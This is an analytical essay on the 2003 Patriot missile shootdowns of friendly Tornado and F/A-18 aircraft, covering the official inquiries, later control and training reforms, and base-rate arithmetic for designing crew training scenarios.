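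Hawley gives a different account ten years later in *Patriot Wars*. The system had reported a missile where there was none, a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. When the PAC-3 interceptor neared that location, it switched on its own radar seeker, searched for a target, and found the F/A-18. Hawley has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain that they were engaging the aircraft.

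This explanation depends on the type of interceptor. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), two PAC-3s killed White, the F/A-18 pilot, while an older PAC-2 destroyed the Tornado. The explanation for the F/A-18 includes a step involving the PAC-3's seeker. No such step is needed for the Tornado, because the British board found that the system had tracked and misclassified the aircraft itself.

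The interference between Patriot radars that Postol proposed could have caused the false track. In one worked example, a jet flying at 85% of the speed of sound produces a ghost that follows the path of an Al Samoud missile for about 25 seconds, long enough for a battery to fire. Postol told MIT Technology Review that an interceptor should search only a limited area, but two of those that hit friendly aircraft had turned a long way to reach targets on quite different paths. He disagrees that the interceptor merely found whatever was nearby, and concluded that something was also wrong with how the missiles locked on and homed in.

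The agreement between the two batteries is hard to reconcile with Postol's reconstruction. Each radar's ghost appears along its own line of sight to the aircraft, so two radars in different places should not show ghosts in the same spot. If their lines of sight meet at 60 degrees and each ghost is 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft, the ghosts are also 15 kilometres apart. The battalion could have treated them as one missile only if its software matched tracks very loosely or the two batteries went wrong in different ways. The defence analyst John Pike told Riggs that every radar was reporting a separate track and that the computer had become confused. That would fit loose matching, but Pike was describing the problem in general, not reporting a finding about 2 April.

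The accounts may each describe part of the same event. Interference could have created a false track near White's aircraft, and the software could then have combined the false track's movements with the aircraft's real echo. Operators would have seen one missile symbol, which Central Command could reasonably describe as a misidentified aircraft and Hawley as a false missile. The second F/A-18's symbol changed from unknown to missile, which supports misclassification, at least for that aircraft. The battalion's electronic data recorders might have settled the matter, but Riggs reports that none was working.

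The difference matters for training. If the symbol belonged to a mislabelled aircraft, the additional track data should have shown an aircraft's speed and height, and a crew that had practised this check could have caught the mistake. If it belonged to a ghost of the kind Postol describes, the data might have shown a missile's speed and rate of descent. The wrong label would then have seemed correct even to a careful operator, who would have needed a different clue, such as a friendly aircraft close to the track or the lack of any launch detected by satellite.

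## How much the inquiries blamed on training

Findings from four official inquiries into the shootdowns are at least partly public, and none of them names training as the only cause. The US Army's board of inquiry harshly criticized the training, while press accounts of US Central Command's findings do not mention it. They differ partly because each body had different questions to answer.

### Four inquiries and their questions

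A Defense Science Board task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004 to identify the lessons of Patriot's performance in Iraq and decide whether the Army could build them into later versions of Patriot and into MEADS, its planned successor. Judging the crews was not part of its task. It heard 40 briefings, including ones from the Army Inspector General, the Air Force's friendly-fire investigators, Central Command, the Center for Naval Analyses and Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon. One of its seven meetings was entirely about IFF. Only one briefing had "training" in its title, and it concerned the move to MEADS.

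The British board investigated only the loss of the Tornado, and it had better physical evidence, from the wreckage and the data recorder. But it had no authority over American crews or software. According to the Ministry of Defence, the board recommended that British liaison officers at Central Command follow up on what the Americans did.

Central Command reported on both losses. Its findings on the F/A-18 took more than 20 months to appear because its commander, General John Abizaid, asked for a review. A spokeswoman told The Washington Post that she did not know the outcome of the review.

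| Inquiry | Subject | Public record | Public findings on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board | Lessons for Patriot and its successor | Short summary of a classified report | Part of the third of three shortfalls |
| British board | Loss of the Tornado | Six-page summary | One of eight contributory factors, together with firing doctrine |
| US Central Command | Both losses | News release and a summary | None reported |
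| US Army board | Both losses | Extracts and descriptions from Hawley | Severe criticism |

The Army board criticized training more harshly than the other inquiries did, but its findings are the hardest to check. Its remarks on "rote drills" and a "limited standard" reached the public through Hawley, who was trying to change Patriot training and had reason to pick out those passages. The board may have criticized the software just as severely.

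Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" and named three factors: the failed IFF, the wide criteria for anti-radiation missiles, and the rules of engagement. His statement did not mention training, although the board's summary, published the same day, did.

### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed, and listed three shortfalls instead. The first was in identification friend or foe (IFF). Mode 4, the encrypted IFF query, had "performed very poorly", which was "not exactly a surprise" because it had also done so in many training exercises.

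Other evidence supports this. In July 2003 the Army's lessons-learned centre was circulating a briefing, described by Government Executive, which stated that too few aircraft had been positively identified in exercises and tests in Southwest Asia. The briefing attributed this to "too many points of failure". For example, transponders jammed when too many systems queried them at once, a fault that would tend to get worse as more batteries arrived. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of weapons testing, said that joint tests had found communications problems in telling friend from foe in the early 1990s. In a 1995 report, he attributed some of the trouble to the services' different message formats and methods of matching tracks.

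The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had gathered enough support to fix identification friend or foe (IFF) properly. Coyle, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, says this is because the Pentagon never gave IFF the same importance as its "big-ticket, high-visibility programs".

A known equipment fault is also something to teach, so IFF's poor record counts against the training as well as the transponders.

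The second shortfall was in shared awareness. The Defense Science Board judged that the links and the means of matching tracks between Patriot, the Air Force's AWACS radar planes and the Navy's Aegis ships were "simply not there", though people tended to assume that these systems routinely exchanged data and agreed on which track was which. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Rules may also have been an obstacle. One briefing to the task force covered a ban on moving data in and out of the theatre and limits that Pentagon regulations placed on matching tracks.

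Neither of these problems was unique to Patriot, and Patriot's trainers could not have solved either. The third shortfall involved training. Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks but were poorly suited to this war.

The Defense Science Board's criticism was milder than the Army board's. It complained that crews had prepared for a different war, and a crew could be excellent at fighting off a missile barrage and still be badly prepared for Iraq. The Army board thought the training standard was too low for a weapon as lethal as Patriot, which would be a problem in any war.

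The Army's lessons-learned briefing gives some support to the Defense Science Board's view. It said that tactical control officers had trained for twelve years to focus mainly on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the air had weakened. The certification scenarios did include hostile aircraft, so the neglect may have come from how units spent their time rather than from the scenarios.

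### Negligence, bad rules and a reprimand

In the Tornado case, Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement. American Forces Press Service reported that nobody had been charged or disciplined. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but thought the rules were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft in self-defence. Central Command's published account covers only the crew's conduct and the failed transponder. The British board also asked who had written the rules, the software criteria and the flight procedures, and it found that British instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF were misleading.

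Central Command and the Army board disagreed about discipline in the F/A-18 case. Central Command found that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but its spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". According to Hawley, the Army board recommended a general officer reprimand, a formal rebuke from a general, for the tactical director in the battalion's coordination centre because he had not stopped the engagement. The board determined that the evidence available at the time was enough to justify stopping it, even after the interceptors had left. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias, meaning that the board judged the decision by what people learned only later. Hawley does not say whether the Army issued the reprimand, but the spokeswoman's statement suggests that it did not.

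The Army board had a reasonable case. After the launch, the crew still had a chance to save the aircraft by using the "hold fire" control. The director had not meant to fire yet, and an unexpected launch is a strong sign that something has gone wrong. According to Riggs, whose sources were inside the Army, Echo Battery's screens clearly showed friendly aircraft in the area at the time. Officers at Alpha Battery, facing a similar symbol that night, checked the flight data despite an order to launch. The board had also seen classified evidence that its critics outside the Army have not seen.

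But the director apparently believed that a real missile was heading for Echo. Someone who believed that would have thought that the launch was early but not mistaken, and that destroying the interceptors would leave soldiers exposed to what might be a chemical warhead. The director also had only a few seconds before the interceptors hit to notice the launch, start doubting a track that two batteries had reported, and get an order to Echo's crew.

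The board's judgment may reflect hindsight bias. If the track had been an Iraqi missile and the director had behaved in exactly the same way, the board probably would not have recommended a reprimand for letting the interceptors fly. Its judgment would hold up only if the screens showed something, such as an aircraft's speed, that should have changed the director's mind whatever the target turned out to be. Hawley does not describe the evidence the board relied on. According to Riggs, the battalion's data recorders were not working, so some of the evidence probably came from witnesses who already knew that an American pilot was dead.

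The order to bring the launchers to ready would have been a firmer basis for criticism, because it was dangerous whatever the target was. Even that mistake was partly a training problem, since the standby procedure was at most ten days old. White's father, a former military pilot, did not hold the soldiers responsible. He told Riggs that he worried about low-ranking soldiers being blamed for technical faults.

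### What might have saved each aircraft

We can judge what would have prevented the losses by changing one factor at a time and considering whether the aircraft would have survived. This works better than relying on what the inquiries blamed.

| Change | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Working transponder | Yes, according to the British board | Unclear |
| Tighter criteria for missiles | Probably | Doubtful |
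| Data link to the battalion | More likely to survive | No, Echo was already in contact |
| Crew practised in false alarms | Probably, if it had waited | Possibly, if it had checked the track first |

The Ministry of Defence is definite only about the transponder's role in the loss of the Tornado. The British board wanted tighter criteria for classifying targets as missiles, but did not say that these would have excluded the Tornado's descent. A crew that had practised handling false alarms would have had a reason to delay firing, which would probably have given the software time to reclassify the aircraft.

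Several of these changes might each have been enough, so it makes no sense to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%. The failures multiply:

chance of a shootdown = chance of no IFF reply × chance that the software then mislabels the aircraft × chance that the crew then fires

Suppose, for illustration, that one flight in 100 gives no transponder reply, that the software labels one in 100 of those as a missile, and that crews fire at half of the mislabelled aircraft. Crews would then shoot down about two aircraft in 41,000 sorties. Halving any one of the three chances would reduce the expected number to about one. Training that halved the last chance would therefore prevent as many shootdowns as better transponders that halved the first, if both were equally certain to work. A working transponder protects its own aircraft almost completely, but no air force can keep every transponder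 working, so crews still have to identify some aircraft without a reply.

The F/A-18 is harder to fit into this scheme. The software treats any track that returns a valid Mode 4 reply as friendly, so either White's aircraft gave no valid reply or the missile symbol belonged to another track. If the symbol came from the interference that Postol proposed, even a perfectly working transponder on White's aircraft might not have helped, because a false track has no transponder to send a reply.

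In this case, tighter criteria for ballistic missiles would have been risky because Iraq was firing them, although the Army could have made the category for anti-radiation missiles very narrow with little risk. A link to the battalion did not help either, and only a link to the Navy or the Air Force might have.

Two kinds of practice could have helped Echo. Practice in checking track data could have exposed a mislabelled aircraft, but not a ghost that moved like a missile. If the crew had rehearsed the standby procedure, the director would probably have known that "ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode. This rehearsal would have worked whether the symbol was a mislabelled aircraft or a ghost, provided that the crew used the time it gained to find out more. Its value didn't depend on the mix of tracks in a drill.

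None of this applies to the F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar. Government Executive reported that the crew had left the battery in automatic mode when they took cover, so there may have been nobody at the consoles to use any training.

### Seconds to decide and one screen to go by

*Machine Failing* (2024), an article about software in military accidents, argues that even more experienced operators would probably not have reduced the risk much, because Patriot's identification problems left them with very little time or information to overrule the system. It treats relying on operators to adapt as an "end-of-pipe solution" and traces the losses to the way the Army bought its software. Raytheon worked through a fixed sequence of stages, and soldiers tried the result only when it was too late to change the basic design.

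Hawley spent years pressing for better training, but by 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. He also thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to do that job reliably.

The strength of the objection depends first on how much time the crew had. Hawley's 2007 report put the decision time in the Tornado case at less than ten seconds, while the British board put it at about a minute. These figures may measure different things. Patriot alerts its crew when fewer than ten seconds remain to launch, so Hawley's figure could refer to the last part of the board's minute. The board had witness statements from the crew's side, and its figure is better supported.

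Training would matter even if a crew had only ten seconds to decide. A crew with no time to investigate will do whatever it has learned to do when in doubt, and Patriot crews had learned to fire. Holding fire would have been the better habit against a supposed anti-radiation missile over Kuwait, because Iraq's aircraft were on the ground. The crew needed someone to tell it this beforehand and to change the firing doctrine to match, but it did not need great skill or a second source of information at the moment of decision.

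The objection is much stronger for the F/A-18. Most ballistic missiles that crews fired at were real, so a habit of holding fire would eventually have led to deaths. Echo held fire the next day with only its own screen to go by, but that does not show that a crew could tell false missiles from real ones.

The software and training explanations also overlap more than *Machine Failing* acknowledges. The article quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who writes that operational testing had identified the risk of Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army could therefore have addressed a known problem through software or training, but did neither. Correcting the software would have been the better remedy because it would have protected aircraft from every battery at once, whereas a trained crew would still have had to identify each aircraft correctly. But warning crews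 would have been quicker, and the Army could have done so before the invasion.

Crews could not have trained as easily for the false ballistic missile tracks. An internal Army report quoted by Riggs concluded that the problem could have been smaller if a battery in Jordan, which had seen false tracks before the invasion, had passed on its experience. Even with that warning, crews could not have practised on the tracks until somebody worked out how to reproduce them in a simulator, which Raytheon's trainer in Kuwait had failed to do.

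## Changes to control and training after 2003, and how they tested

The first reform came during the war and needed no new software or training. After the loss of the F/A-18 on 2 April 2003, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, stopped them from firing on their own authority. In the following years, the Army gave crews a new way to hold back an automatic launch, rewrote the software and added false alarms to training, but crews continued to shoot down friendly aircraft in tests.

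### Asking the Air Force first

According to Hawley, the new rule allowed a battery to fire only when the Air Force's controlling authority specifically approved the shot, even if the battery itself seemed to be under attack. Riggs's sources said Echo Battery could still have fired without approval on 3 April, so the rule may have taken a day or more to reach everyone.

If the rule had started earlier, it might well have saved the Tornado, because an Air Force controller could have known that two British aircraft were returning to Ali Al Salem. Echo had also lacked a check on 2 April by someone who did not depend on Patriot radars, and the rule provided one.

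The price was time:

time left to engage = warning time − time to ask and get an answer

A FROG-7 missile gave crews roughly 90 seconds to respond. Suppose a battery sends a request to its battalion, which passes it to the Air Force, and the answer comes back the same way. If each of the four messages takes ten seconds and the decision another ten, the crew has 40 seconds left to track the missile, check it and launch. If each message takes 20 seconds, the crew has no time left.

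Hawley thought the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. It did no harm in practice, because no more Iraqi ballistic missiles came for the batteries to engage, but nobody could have relied on that. All nine successful engagements had taken place in the two weeks from 20 March, about one every 37 hours. Another week at that rate would have brought four or five more missiles.

In 2017 the Air Force still had to authorise any Patriot shot. Controllers could shorten the delay by approving a whole category of target in advance, such as every track the system classifies as a ballistic missile. But the approval would then depend on the classification again, and a false ballistic missile track had led Echo to fire.

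### Weapon Safe

The Army also replaced the improvised practice of keeping launchers on standby with a new setting, Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. Hawley writes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that the setting has the same effect as standby without the drawbacks, and that it is a step back from fully automated engagements.

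When the launchers were on standby, a single order both made them ready and allowed the computer to fire. Weapon Safe separates these steps. With it, the tactical director could have readied the launchers on 2 April without starting an engagement, giving Echo's crew a moment to call up the additional track data. They might still have consented to the engagement a few seconds later, because they believed a missile was heading for them.

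The Weapon Safe setting would probably have done less to protect the Tornado, because a person seems to have ordered that launch. The setting requires someone to approve each shot, but they can do so without a good reason. Hawley complained in 2017 that officials were content to call a system humanly controlled if it had "a warm body at the system's control station".

He was mildly surprised by how much extra training such design changes required. A new control changes the crew's procedures, and crews have to know what it does in each engagement mode. The standby arrangement had failed because crews lacked that knowledge.

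### The Fire Coordination Center and the PDB-6 test

The Defense Science Board wanted the Army to go further and change how Patriot worked as a whole. It recommended "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy", in which operators understand and control each engagement. The Army Research Laboratory had made a similar recommendation a month earlier. The Army's main response was Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), a software upgrade meant to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq.

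Along with the software, the Army tried out a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion's command post. If it worked, this centre would decide whether to fire, in place of the existing combination of the battery's control station and the battalion's coordination centre. Hawley saw this as an implicit admission that two people in a van could no longer run engagements. The model was the combat information centre on the Navy's Aegis cruisers, where a larger team assembles the air picture.

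That model had a bad precedent in the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. After more than ten years of research, the Navy concluded, according to Hawley and colleagues, that its operators needed training in adapting to ambiguous situations and working as a team, and that a bigger room with more screens had not been enough. Hawley wanted the Army to show that the new Patriot centre improved decisions and could do so fast enough for ballistic missiles.

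The user test, in which soldiers operated the upgraded system, ran from the summer of 2006 to early 2007. The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), summarised the results in *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, its 2007 entry on the system. Patriot crews fired at two short-range ballistic missiles and a cruise missile, and hit all three. In a demonstration, Patriot also exchanged information with other air defence systems much better than it had in the last one, in 2002.

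The air battles went worse. Hawley, whose team helped evaluate the tests, reports that friendly aircraft losses were still "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections. Nobody was killed in these tests, but the human errors resembled those of 2003.

Hawley does not give a count, though even a few would be striking. Over Iraq, Patriot crews shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. If a test included 1,000 friendly flights, then at that rate

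expected losses = 1,000 ÷ 20,500 ≈ 0.05

or one loss in about twenty such tests. Several losses in one test therefore mean that the scenarios contained far more confusing situations than an average day over Iraq, or that the crews did worse, or both. The result shows that the weakness remained, but not how often it would cause a loss in war.

The laboratory had expected problems after watching the test unit prepare from autumn 2005. The unit completed its training events without reaching the required standard of performance. Trainers spent too little time on air battles and gave poor feedback, much as they had before the war. The poor preparation also made the test hard to interpret. If a badly prepared crew using new software shoots down a friendly aircraft, the evaluator cannot tell whether a well-prepared crew would have avoided the mistake, or whether the new centre would have helped.

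The Army had only one simulator that could feed targets into a real Patriot battery, so it could test only one battery at a time and could not properly recreate the false agreement between two batteries on 2 April. The Army had also not yet made its simulators represent IFF, as DOT&E had asked. It later acquired a second simulator for the next upgrade.

DOT&E found that PDB-6 had increased some operators' workload and that some operations demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley says the request to release the software mostly ignored the problems with training and human performance.

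He later wrote that the Army had changed Patriot's chain of command to increase oversight of firing decisions. But the Fire Coordination Center does not seem to have replaced the van. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) still describes the control station crew as supervising the automation directly, while the battalion's centre coordinates several stations and has only a limited ability to affect them remotely.

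### Mode 5 and the new command system

Better identification would reduce how often crews have to make these judgments. The United States and its NATO allies have since replaced Mode 4 with Mode 5, an IFF system with stronger encryption that can also report an aircraft's position. In the earlier illustration, one flight in 100 gave no reply, which led to about two losses in 41,000 sorties. If Mode 5 cut failures to one flight in 1,000 and nothing else changed, expected losses would fall to 0.2. But Mode 5 would not help with a power failure like the Tornado's, or with a false track.

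The largest change to control is the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS). According to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense*, IBCS connects Patriot radars, Patriot launchers and Sentinel radars to one network. Soldiers watch the combined air picture and direct engagements from new operations centres. The Army plans to add other sensors and weapons.

This addresses the Defense Science Board's complaint that a Patriot battery could be very much alone. A different type of radar is also less likely to repeat a Patriot radar's mistake. On 2 April, agreement between a Patriot and a Sentinel would have been better evidence of a real missile than agreement between two Patriots. But the benefit depends on how the software combines the reports. If it merges a false track with a real aircraft, every operator on the network may see the same convincing error.

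The Army finished the system's initial operational test in October 2022, and DOT&E wrote a classified report to inform the April 2023 decision on full-rate production. The test exposed deficiencies, and in its 2024 assessment DOT&E was still asking the Army to finish correcting them and demonstrate that the corrections worked. A follow-on test was scheduled for the summer of 2024 and later moved to the spring of 2025.

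The flight test followed on 2 October 2025, when soldiers using IBCS intercepted two manoeuvring cruise missiles (Sherman, 2025, *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test*). The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, stated in EDR Magazine's *Integrated battle command system intercepts cruise missiles in key test* that Navy units also took part. Closer links with the Navy might have helped Echo, because the F/A-18 had come from an aircraft carrier.

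By then the Army was already sending production equipment to Europe and the Indo-Pacific, according to EDR Magazine's *Integrated battle command system proves performance in flight test* (2025). A new radar that works through IBCS and covers all directions instead of one sector was at an earlier stage. DOT&E expected it to undergo more operational testing in fiscal year 2026, before the Army issued it for use on Guam.

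Successful intercepts are evidence that the network can direct a missile to its target. They are weak evidence about fratricide, because fatal mistakes are so rare. A statistical rule of thumb applies when a test produces no errors at all:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of friendly flights in the test

If crews handle 300 friendly flights without shooting one down, the true error rate could still be as high as one in 100, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that IBCS does better than the one loss in 20,500 sorties over Iraq, they would need about 61,500 friendly flights without a shootdown.

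No live exercise is that large, so evaluators need simulation, which has been a weak point. DOT&E judged a November 2023 test campaign inadequate for assessing effectiveness because the models of the new radar were immature and nobody had formally approved them for that purpose.

Evaluators also have to measure what operators do. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office's head wrote that assessing workload, fatigue and usability was more critical than ever, and that surveys were often the only way to do this. Hawley had warned in 2007 against relying on questionnaires alone, because operators new to a system often "don't know what they don't know". Evaluators can learn from a survey that an operator felt overloaded, but to find out whether the operator believed a false track, they have to put one on the screen and watch how the operator responds.

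### When a surprise becomes routine

Similarly, the Defense Science Board recommended upgrading Patriot's training and simulators so that crews could practise on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

Hawley and colleagues agreed, but warned that adding the events of 2003 to existing scenarios would not be enough. They drew on another of Rasmussen's arguments, that an abnormal event becomes routine once trainers repeat it often enough. A crew that has seen several descending aircraft labelled as anti-radiation missiles may learn a drill for that case and then treat the problem as solved, although the same software could fail in other ways.

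The laboratory had already estimated that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same people. If that holds for surprises, a crew that trains on one surprise a week needs about 17 different surprises a year, and probably more if crews talk to each other. Hawley and Mares also cite a warning by Sidney Dekker, who studies human error, that practice on difficult problems can mislead trainees who assume the examples cover everything they will meet.

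Hawley and colleagues proposed instead that, once a crew had mastered the routine, trainers should make the scenarios steadily more varied and difficult, and an expert should explain after each one what the crew had got wrong and why. They argued that crews had to be allowed to fail, because people learn quickly from failure, and they objected to the Army's habit of easing trainees forward while keeping them from making mistakes.

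Hawley and Mares suggested offsetting turnover by training Patriot crews as aircrews are trained, in communicating, sharing tasks and backing one another up. In a study of Army aviation that they cite, this training produced results equivalent to keeping the same crews together. It might therefore help a Patriot unit recover some of what it loses when people leave.

Hawley and colleagues also wanted a career path that kept operators at the console. Army aviation has warrant officers, specialists who keep flying while other officers move into staff jobs and command. The laboratory thought a Patriot operator's work was as demanding as flying.

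### A demonstration of coached practice

The laboratory and the Army's air defence school then tried the method with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. The demonstration used deliberate practice, in which trainees work repeatedly on particular skills while an expert watches and corrects them. It had training equipment, trial lessons and experienced soldiers as instructors.

It was meant to fill a gap in the middle of Patriot training. Units mostly practised on the simulator built into their own equipment, which the laboratory considered a poor setting for developing expertise. Automation is part of the reason. On a manual system a beginner can start with simple tasks and add harder ones, whereas an automated system may perform most tasks from the start and leave little to practise. A separate facility could connect crews to the rest of the chain of command for advanced exercises,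 but its staff often had to give visiting crews remedial lessons first.

The project aimed to show what such training would look like, how well it would work and how people would receive it. In the Armed Forces Journal article, Hawley reports positive results on all three. He does not give the number of participants, the measures or any comparison with ordinary training, so the results are hard to judge. The people who had proposed the method also helped to run the trial. The trial suggests that coached practice is feasible and that soldiers would accept it, but it does not show that trained crews would shoot down fewer friendly aircraft.

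The air defence community became receptive to one part of the idea, and units were able to acquire stand-alone trainers to supplement the simulators in their own equipment. But by 2011 there had been little progress on restructuring training around deliberate practice, which Hawley's team considered the most important reform. Units could order trainers, but coaching also needs experienced instructors and time with the same trainees, and Patriot units were short of both.

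### The same finding in later tests

DOT&E kept finding that crews lacked the expertise the system needed.

| Software build | User test | What DOT&E found about operators |
|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | 2006–07 | Some operations needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided |
| PDB-6.5 | Planned for 2009 | Training was inadequate for complex engagements |
| PDB-7 | May 2012 to January 2013 | Training remained inadequate for complex engagements |

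In its 2013 assessment of PDB-7, DOT&E reported that the upgraded system performed better than PDB-6.5 against some threats and worse against others. The Army had not evaluated its operating procedures thoroughly before the test, and some of those it chose made performance worse. Many experienced operators had also transferred to units about to deploy, which left the test unit with many beginners and large differences in skill.

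The result matters despite that staffing problem. DOT&E did ask the Army to use test units with a more representative range of skill, but it had reached the same conclusion about training in the two previous tests. Patriot units also normally lost experienced people, so a battery that works well only with its best operators will not always work well in war.

By 2013 the Army had dealt with 14 of DOT&E's 21 outstanding recommendations on Patriot. The seven that remained included "Improve Patriot training" and a request, first made in 2005, to test Patriot during joint and coalition exercises with large numbers of different aircraft. Such an exercise would have resembled the traffic over Iraq more closely than a test range with a few targets.

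Two other open recommendations also relate to the events of 2003. DOT&E wanted a flight test against a target that behaved like an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon the system had mistaken the Tornado for. The Army had scheduled one for December 2007, but six years later DOT&E was still asking for a test that could check the computer models. It also wanted targets launched without warning during long periods of waiting. A crew that knows when the target is due doesn't need to stay alert, and has good reason to believe that the first missile to appear is real.

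### Crew training in 2017 and 2019

Hawley gave the Army some credit in 2017 for accepting that the system could be wrong, which he considered the most important change. Training included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught operators how to query the system about a track to confirm or reject its classification.

Most of these changes, however, were added to older courses. Training was not much longer, and operators still moved on before they became fully proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced something they had not trained for. The laboratory had predicted this would happen if the Army taught crews only the surprises it already knew about.

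The most detailed public account of crew training since then is the 2019 study by Drzymala and colleagues, which the Army sponsored. They interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators. The 15 operators averaged 2.9 years' experience with the system. That is longer than the two years of full-time practice that Hawley and colleagues cite as a minimum for expertise, but operators in a Patriot unit also do a great deal besides practicing air battles.

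The researchers asked the soldiers to rank eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission, with eight points for the worst.

| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failure to combine critical information into a picture of the situation | 5.6 |
| Poor understanding of one's own role in the battle | 5.1 |
| Fixing on one piece of information and neglecting the rest | 4.8 |
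| Losing track of the system's current mode | 4.3 |
| Difficulty identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
| Having to do two jobs at once | 2.8 |

The low score for automation bias may be a sign of progress. Most soldiers said the Army had stressed the consequences of this bias so heavily that they would not simply accept the system's recommendation to fire, as crews before 2003 had learned to do. But people are poor judges of their own biases, and an interview cannot show what a soldier would do with a missile symbol on the screen and ten seconds left.

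Warrant officers, the technical specialists of the air defence branch, worried more about automation bias than the other groups did. Drzymala and colleagues suggest that soldiers who know the system better may be more aware of the danger, though the groups were too small to test this. The most experienced soldiers also pointed out that operators could rely on the system too much in ways other than following its instructions to fire. For example, an operator who does not understand how a maintenance fault affects the radar may trust a display that the fault has made unreliable.

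Track identification also scored fairly low. Most soldiers saw little difficulty as long as they followed the procedures, partly because several people now share the task. Sharing the task is an improvement only if those people have different information, which they did not on 2 April.

Soldiers disagreed about whether crews were likely to lose track of the system's mode. Some dismissed the problem because their training covered it, while others warned that losing track could lead to fratricide, as it had when the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready.

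Soldiers worried most about not understanding the system, which suggests a weakness in their training. Trainers still taught and assessed system operation mainly as a series of procedures. Soldiers said they had learned much of what they knew about how the system worked by studying on their own, especially on deployments, where they had time and access to the equipment. Crews who most needed this knowledge when they arrived in a war zone might therefore gain it only later.

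Staying alert was equally hard to teach at home. Operators on deployment typically worked shifts of 12 to 24 hours, but seldom watched a screen for that long in training. An hour-long scenario full of attacks gives crews no practice at noticing one odd track after many quiet hours. The more experienced soldiers linked fading attention to growing reliance on the automation.

Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven changes. One was to teach operators why the system behaves as it does, not just which settings to change. Another was to have crews work through scenarios away from the consoles, tracing the indirect effects of their actions. The Army Research Institute has developed the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer with similar aims. Its computer-based lessons, meant for new tactical control officers and assistants, cover how experts handle complex and poorly defined problems. Like the earlier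 stand-alone trainers, it can help only if units make time for it.

The researchers also wanted a standard way to measure the skills behind a good decision. Evaluators mostly judged a crew by outcomes, such as whether it destroyed the incoming missile and avoided shooting down a friendly aircraft. A crew can achieve both without checking anything if every missile symbol in the scenario is correct.

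## Choosing the mix of friendly and hostile tracks for training

An obvious remedy would be to train crews on the track mix of 2003, with about 4,560 friendly tracks for each missile. But that would take a great deal of console time. Suppose a simulator shows a crew 200 new tracks an hour, a figure invented for illustration. Then

time between missiles = 4,560 ÷ 200 ≈ 23 hours

and the crew needs about 205 hours, or five working weeks, to meet nine missiles.

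Even that would be far busier than the war was for most crews, because the ratio describes the whole theatre. By the Army's count, 54 batteries had nine engagements among them in 720 hours, or one per battery in about six months of continuous operation. A training scenario that accurately copied one crew's war would usually contain no missiles, so the crew would learn a lot about friendly traffic without practising its mission of shooting missiles down.

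### How much evidence a shot needs

The track mix affects how much evidence a crew should want before it fires. Signal detection theory, which grew partly out of work on radar, offers a rule for this. It relies on the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the evidence fits a hostile track than a friendly one:

likelihood ratio = chance of this evidence if the track is hostile ÷ chance of this evidence if it is friendly

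Let p be the base rate, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. The crew should fire when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a wrong shot ÷ cost of a missed missile)

The term (1 − p) ÷ p is the number of friendly tracks for each hostile one. The rule comes from comparing the expected losses from firing and from holding fire. Once the crew has seen the evidence, the odds that the track is hostile are the likelihood ratio times p ÷ (1 − p). Holding fire has the higher expected loss when those odds, multiplied by the loss from a missed missile, exceed the loss from a wrong shot.

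| Track mix | Friendly tracks per hostile track | Threshold with equal costs | Threshold if a missed missile costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even drill | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Invented raid: 50 missiles and drones, 100 friendly aircraft | 2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Iraq 2003, all 23 missiles in the Army's later count | 1,800 | 1,800 | 18 |
| Iraq 2003, nine missiles engaged | 4,560 | 4,560 | 46 |

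At a threshold of 0.01, a crew should fire even if the evidence fits a friendly aircraft 50 times better than a missile.

In the earlier example, every missile raises an alarm and the software mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. In a drill with equal numbers of friendly and hostile tracks, that is far above both thresholds, so the crew can fire at once. In the 2003 mix, it is below the threshold if missing a missile and shooting down a friendly aircraft are equally bad, but well above it if missing a missile is 100 times as bad.

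In the second result, 82% of the alarms would be false. Firing at all of them would shoot down 41 friendly aircraft, and firing at none would let nine missiles through. If a missed missile does more than about 4.6 times as much harm as a wrong shot, a crew with no time to learn more would do less harm overall by firing at every alarm, even though each track is probably friendly.

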